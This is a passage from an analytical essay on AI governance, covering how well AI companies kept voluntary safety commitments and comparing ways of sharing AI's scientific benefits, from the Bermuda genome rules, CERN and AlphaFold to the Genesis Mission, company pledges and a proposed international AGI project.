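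A company could have kept a promise and still scored zero, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues accepted companies' own accounts and used no leaks, journalism or outside analysis. The study is therefore better evidence that the public couldn't check the promises than that companies kept half of them.

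We also can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did for each part. They also want commitments to specify what counts as proof. For the Accord, the report would be due by the end of March 2027. Five of its six signatories, all except xAI, have experience with such promises because they also made the 2023 commitments.

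At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by others, pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to define unacceptable levels of risk, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues later assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

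Unlike the scores for the 2023 commitments, these scores measure the quality of a company's framework, so a company could keep its promise to publish one and still get 8 per cent. The Seoul pledge's clear deadline helped outsiders see who had published, but the pledge left companies to decide how good a framework had to be. The Accord's deadlines for hiring auditors and writing internal standards have the same weakness.

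### The case for general principles

Vague principles have a long history in AI. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 sets of ethical guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were also common. But the guidelines differed on what these words meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

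The same year, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt explained why agreement on principles might change little. Medicine has broad principles too, but doctors share the aim of helping patients, and their profession has long-established norms and tested ways of putting its principles into practice. A doctor who ignores the principles can also lose the right to practise. AI developers had no equivalent, though the EU's AI Act and outside auditors have since begun to provide some accountability, mostly for safety and documentation rather than for promises to let the public decide.

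Uncertainty is still one good reason to state a principle without a plan, but it justifies leaving open only the content of future decisions, not the procedure for making them. Altman recalls that OpenAI once worried about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and now considers the worry misplaced. If OpenAI had written a detailed public procedure around that fear, it would have been protecting people from the wrong thing. But the less a company can foresee its decisions, the more useful it is to settle in advance who will make them. A national constitution, for example, sets out how a parliament passes laws without predicting what the laws will be.

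Another reason is that general wording lets people who disagree act together. If the Accord had promised a law, Sacks might have opposed it, and if it had ruled one out, Amodei might not have signed. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended such arrangements in 1995 as *incompletely theorised agreements*. People can agree to protect an endangered species, for example, without first settling their religious differences. Some may think that God requires it, while others want to preserve a source of new medicines.

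But Sunstein was most enthusiastic about agreements on particular results, in which people leave their deeper reasons unsettled. He warned that when people agree on an abstraction but disagree about cases, the agreement can hide how far apart they are. His argument therefore supports the Accord more than OpenAI's principles. A trade unionist who fears for jobs and a scientist who fears extinction can both support an outside audit by 31 December. They may both support "democratic processes" too, but could later discover that one meant a vote in Congress and the other a worldwide referendum.

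General principles can also grow into binding rules, as Landemore hopes hers will. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 led to two treaties that turned most of its rights into law. But the treaties came into force only in 1976, 28 years after the declaration, and binding rules for AI may be needed sooner than that.

Keeping a principle general is a good choice only until somebody has to make a decision it covers. If nobody has said who decides, the people already in charge do, and for most key decisions about AI those people work at AI companies. OpenAI reached that point some time ago, since it decides every few months what its next model may do. It could leave most "key decisions" undefined for now and answer the seven questions for just one, such as when to alert a teenager's parents. If it then carried out a result it disliked, people would have a reason to believe the rest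 of the promise.

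## Sharing the benefits of AI for science

A company that wanted to hand over just one decision to the people AI affects might start with science, because its goals are popular. Few people object to a cure for malaria, and many who signed the Statement on Superintelligence still want AI tools for specific problems in medicine and energy. An Anthropic survey found Americans eager for AI's benefits, with little difference between parties, regions or levels of education, but only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

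*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) discusses the principle that AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". The principle came out of a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, whose organisers kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. A company could follow this one by selling a drug to millions of people or by giving away the formula. Like other agreements on wording, it leaves such trade-offs to be settled later.

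### Six things to share

Suppose a company uses AI to find a malaria drug. It could share at least six things, and each has its own likely objectors.

| What is shared | What sharing would mean | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The company publishes the drug's structure for anyone to make | Investors who expected a patent |
| Data | It releases its laboratory measurements, including the failures | Patients whose records it used |
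| Computing power | University scientists get time on its machines | Customers waiting for the same machines |
| Access to models | Any laboratory can use the AI that found the drug | Safety researchers who fear that somebody will design a toxin |
| Income | Countries that hosted the trials get part of the revenue | Shareholders |
| Choice of problems | People in malarial countries help decide what the AI works on next | Funders who would rather treat baldness |

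Finlay, of the Partnership on AI, cites CERN, the human genome and protein structures as successes of open or shared research. All three were successes, but what was shared and who was in charge differed in each case.

### The Bermuda rules

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded international effort to read all of human DNA. In February 1996, about 50 people, mostly heads of sequencing laboratories and their funders, met in Bermuda to decide what to do with the data. They agreed that laboratories should release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters automatically, preferably within 24 hours. The whole sequence would be in the public domain, free for research and commercial development. This was a demanding commitment because scientists usually kept their data to themselves until they had published a paper.

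The rules worked without a treaty because the main funders, such as the Wellcome Trust in Britain and the National Institutes of Health in the United States, could make data release a condition of a grant. Germany's programme had promised companies early access to its data but dropped the promise under pressure from its partners. Patients and the wider public were not represented at the meeting.

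Releasing data to everyone also means releasing it to rivals. The Catalan newspaper Ara describes the race to sequence human DNA between public laboratories and Celera, a company headed by the geneticist Craig Venter. Celera could download the public data, add it to its own and sell access to the combination, but the public laboratories could not do the same with Celera's data.

In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first, and controlled until the public project caught up, with genes that were public from the start. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent, although the restrictions lasted two years at most. This is strong evidence for sharing data early. It doesn't settle whether the world would have been better off without Celera, since the competition probably made the public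 project finish sooner.

### CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shares machines that few countries could afford alone. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and it had 25 members in 2025. Each member sends two delegates to the governing Council, usually an official and a scientist, and has one vote. A simple majority settles most questions. Approving the budget requires a two-thirds majority, and admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote.

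Members pay according to their national income. The five largest contributors cover roughly two thirds of the budget but have only five of the 25 votes, so in principle the others could outvote them on most matters. The large contributors keep some leverage because they can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983.

CERN's founding convention bars work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Under a 2020 policy, its large experiments start to release research-quality data about five years after collecting them, which gives the people who built the detectors time to publish first. CERN also gave up possibly large earnings in 1993, when it put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain.

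Physicists have a lot of influence over which problems CERN works on. They propose the experiments, other physicists review them, and a scientist usually sits in each national delegation. A taxpayer who would rather spend the money on cancer research has to persuade a government. The United States has no vote because it isn't a member, but many American scientists work on the experiments, so a country can share in CERN's science without helping to govern it.

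### The AlphaFold database

AlphaFold is a series of AI systems from Google DeepMind that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, which helps scientists work out what the protein does and which drugs might affect it. In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body, opened a free database with about 350,000 predicted structures. A year later it had more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. Anyone, including drug companies, may use the predictions if they credit the source. DeepMind also published the code for AlphaFold 2 and, from January 2022, allowed commercial use of the trained model.

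DeepMind made these decisions. Neither the institute, which runs the database, nor the scientists whose work had made AlphaFold possible had the power to make DeepMind treat the next version the same way. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment and deposited in the public Protein Data Bank over five decades, with no condition that systems trained on them stay open.

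AlphaFold 3, which appeared in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. This time DeepMind published the paper without the code. Outsiders could use a website that limited daily predictions, barred commercial work, and didn't let them test most potential drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind released the code six months later, but it gives the trained model only to academics who apply and still bars commercial use.

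DeepMind explained that it wanted to help scientists without undercutting Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses the technology to develop drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic described a more accurate successor but released neither the model nor the details of the method. The database is still free, but the newest models, which are the closest to producing income, are closed.

Withholding a model may only delay others, since academic groups released open systems similar to AlphaFold 3 within months. But those groups could do this because the Protein Data Bank was open to them too. If Isomorphic's advantage comes from private laboratory data, outsiders will find it harder to catch up.

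### Public programmes

The largest public programme is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). In October, the Energy Department, which leads the programme, announced another $159 million for second-phase projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

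Genesis mainly shares computing power, data and access to models. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Credits are less useful than cash to a scientist who needs to hire a technician, and providing them costs the donor less than their list price.

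Scientists have submitted more than 5,000 project proposals to the Genesis Mission, the largest response in the Energy Department's history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. But the executive order behind the programme left the list of national challenges to the Energy Secretary and the White House. Universities therefore have much more say in how to tackle the challenges than in choosing them, and patients' groups have no formal role in either. The programme's aims include national security and "energy dominance", which would not belong among CERN's aims.

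Researchers also disagree about who is paying for Genesis. According to some reports, the Energy Department has diverted money to it from other research. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the programme, disputed this in his interview with Zhang. Physicists who lose grants to AI projects might not see those projects as a shared benefit.

The technology site Tecnobits reports that European experts see a risk that Genesis will concentrate power, and want an open, democratic alternative. The European Union's answer is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the European Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million to pool computing power, data, funding and expertise for researchers. The Commission sets the terms with national governments, which review the spending plans. Scientists advise and apply for resources, much as they do in the United States. RAISE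 may turn out more open than Genesis, but it gives the public no more direct a vote than Genesis does.

NSERC's *2025 Research 7+ Meeting Report* describes a third, transatlantic programme. Public research bodies from the G7 countries, the EU and Spain met in Ottawa in November 2025 and agreed on three joint projects. The first is a pilot for an AI Research Commons, which is mostly a way of sharing skilled people. The second would let researchers use one another's data across borders, and the third is a set of principles for using AI responsibly in research. The commitments are "aspirational and not binding".

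This meeting did let outsiders comment on which problems to work on. On the first day, academics and specialists in medicine, engineering and ethics warned that large companies might set the direction of research. They pointed out that AI for preventing disease and for family doctors had received less attention than AI for discovering drugs, even though it could help more people. They also praised small models built for mundane problems, such as smells from a wastewater plant, though people who live near such plants presumably did not attend. The funding bodies then decided what to commit to.

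### Company pledges

Anthropic has made some of the most specific promises. It has committed $150 million over three years to Genesis, according to its *Partnerships*. Its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announces free or discounted Claude subscriptions for 10,000 scientists for a year. It also gives free credits for selected projects, and its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partners in that programme. Anthropic decides which scientists receive this support, though they choose their own questions. A laboratory that has built its work around Claude may have to start paying after the first year.

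Shared benefits are also the last of five goals in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). On the introductory web page, *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic defines success to mean that benefits "reach people everywhere, and the opportunities AI creates are distributed". The definition doesn't specify how much each person should get or who does the distributing.

The report's foreword gives more concrete examples. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present, and the team is now trying to find out why. The women may benefit a great deal from this work. Of the six things, though, the team got access to a model and the clinics got results, but neither got income from the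 model or a say in what Anthropic builds next.

Anthropic has promised to share income through a separate fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the fund 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion in shares, and at a value of $1.5 trillion the board could raise the fund's stake to 7 per cent, or $105 billion. The company might give the money to charities or directly to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs.

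Anthropic would own the fund outright, so the recipients would have no vote on who gets what. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, helps choose Anthropic's board and wrote a closing commentary for the Public Benefit Report, but its trustees don't represent the recipients. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) say the company has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

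OpenAI's version is larger and has a similar weakness. When the company restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The foundation and the company had largely the same board members. Of the seven questions a workable plan has to answer, both companies have been clearest about how much they will give and vaguest about who else decides.

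### Who gets the credit

Credit for a discovery can be shared freely, but scientists' jobs and grants depend on it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes, though nobody yet knew what it did.

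Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found essentially the same thing. The team had shared this unpublished work with Claude while using the model for research. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than Anthropic suggested.

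Both accounts could be largely true. The DNA databases are public, and two groups searching them for unusual patterns may well find the same one. To determine how much the agents did alone, an outsider would need the full record of Anthropic's instructions to them. To determine whether Copenhagen's work played any part, the outsider would also need to check what Anthropic's model and staff had access to. No rule requires a company to let outsiders inspect either.

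In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked the proof, and in November a committee of five outside experts accepted it. But the committee said, in a report by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, which was already public.

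OpenAI can fairly say that the proof is correct, as the committee agreed, and that its model completed an argument nobody else had completed. But a proof checker only tests whether each step follows from the last, not who thought of it. OpenAI could fix most of this by adding citations. In the enzyme case, there may be nothing to cite, because Copenhagen's work was unpublished.

Genome scientists faced a version of this problem after Bermuda. A laboratory that released its data overnight could see a rival publish the first analysis. In 2003, at a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, funders and scientists agreed that laboratories would keep releasing data early and users would leave them the chance to publish the first broad analysis. AI companies and scientists could make a similar agreement about unpublished work that passes through a chatbot. According to NSERC, the researchers in Ottawa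 suggested a starting point, which is for scientists to log the prompts and outputs they use and document which contributions came from people and which from AI. Without a rule like this, the safest course for a scientist with a good idea is to keep it away from the model, so fewer people benefit from the idea or the model.

### An international AI project

Some people want governments to build advanced AI together and share what it produces. They often call the idea a "CERN for AI", but one of the most detailed versions, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is instead modelled on Intelsat, an organisation governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposal is a rough draft, and its author expects many of the details to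 be wrong.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work inside it. Countries and companies would own shares, but only countries would vote:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
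| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the shares, could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If all shares carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together have 67 per cent, just enough to meet the first requirement. But shares owned by companies carry no votes. If the 10 per cent for countries in good standing also carried none, and companies bought the remaining 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78 per cent. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders, and the draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out that requirement.

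A country outside the project is in good standing if it doesn't train models above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without permission and doesn't attack members. It gets cheap but restricted access to the project's AI and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. It also gets a share of 10 per cent of the profits. Half of that 10 per cent is split equally between countries and half by population. Outside countries that aren't in good standing are excluded from all trade related to AI.

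Suppose the project made a profit of $100 billion and 190 countries qualified. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people, about 82 million, would get $26 million from the half of the shared money split equally among countries and $50 million from the half split by population, or about 93 cents per person. Even a profit of $1 trillion would provide only about $9 per person. Access to the AI itself might be worth much more, but the members would decide how much to restrict it and whether the country was still in good standing.

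Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. The original Intelsat, a satellite company, gives this argument some support, because the United States began with a share of about 61 per cent and lost its majority once permanent agreements took effect in 1973. But Intelsat's early decisions were easier to reverse than an early decision about superintelligence would be.

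### From benefits to risks

Sharing the benefits of AI might help countries agree about risk if they receive those benefits in return for restraint. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Forethought proposes a similar exchange, but at 93 cents per person, the payment would mainly attract countries that could never have trained a frontier model. China could train one, and it would give up far more. The threat of exclusion from trade is the stronger incentive, if enough of the world's trade is with members.

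CERN is a limited precedent for agreement on governing AI. Its members could agree on physics because their convention excluded weapons work, and two of them, Britain and France, still built nuclear weapons at home. Similarly, the US National Science Foundation took part in the Ottawa meeting nine months after the US government had refused to sign the Paris declaration on AI. Governments can evidently share research while disagreeing about regulation. This makes scientific cooperation easier to start, but it also means that such cooperation needn't lead to agreement on anything else.

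Technology shared for its benefits can also be used to cause harm. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. An AI model that designs proteins for medicines may also help someone design a toxin, so people who agree on sharing results may still disagree about sharing the model. The database of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures was comparatively easy to agree on because it gave everyone the predictions without requiring anyone to share a more general tool.

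Sharing income could make restraint harder. A health ministry that pays for clinics out of the project's profits would lose money whenever the project paused for safety tests, as would every shareholder with a vote. The members could reduce this pressure by setting aside part of the profits in good years and paying them out during a pause.
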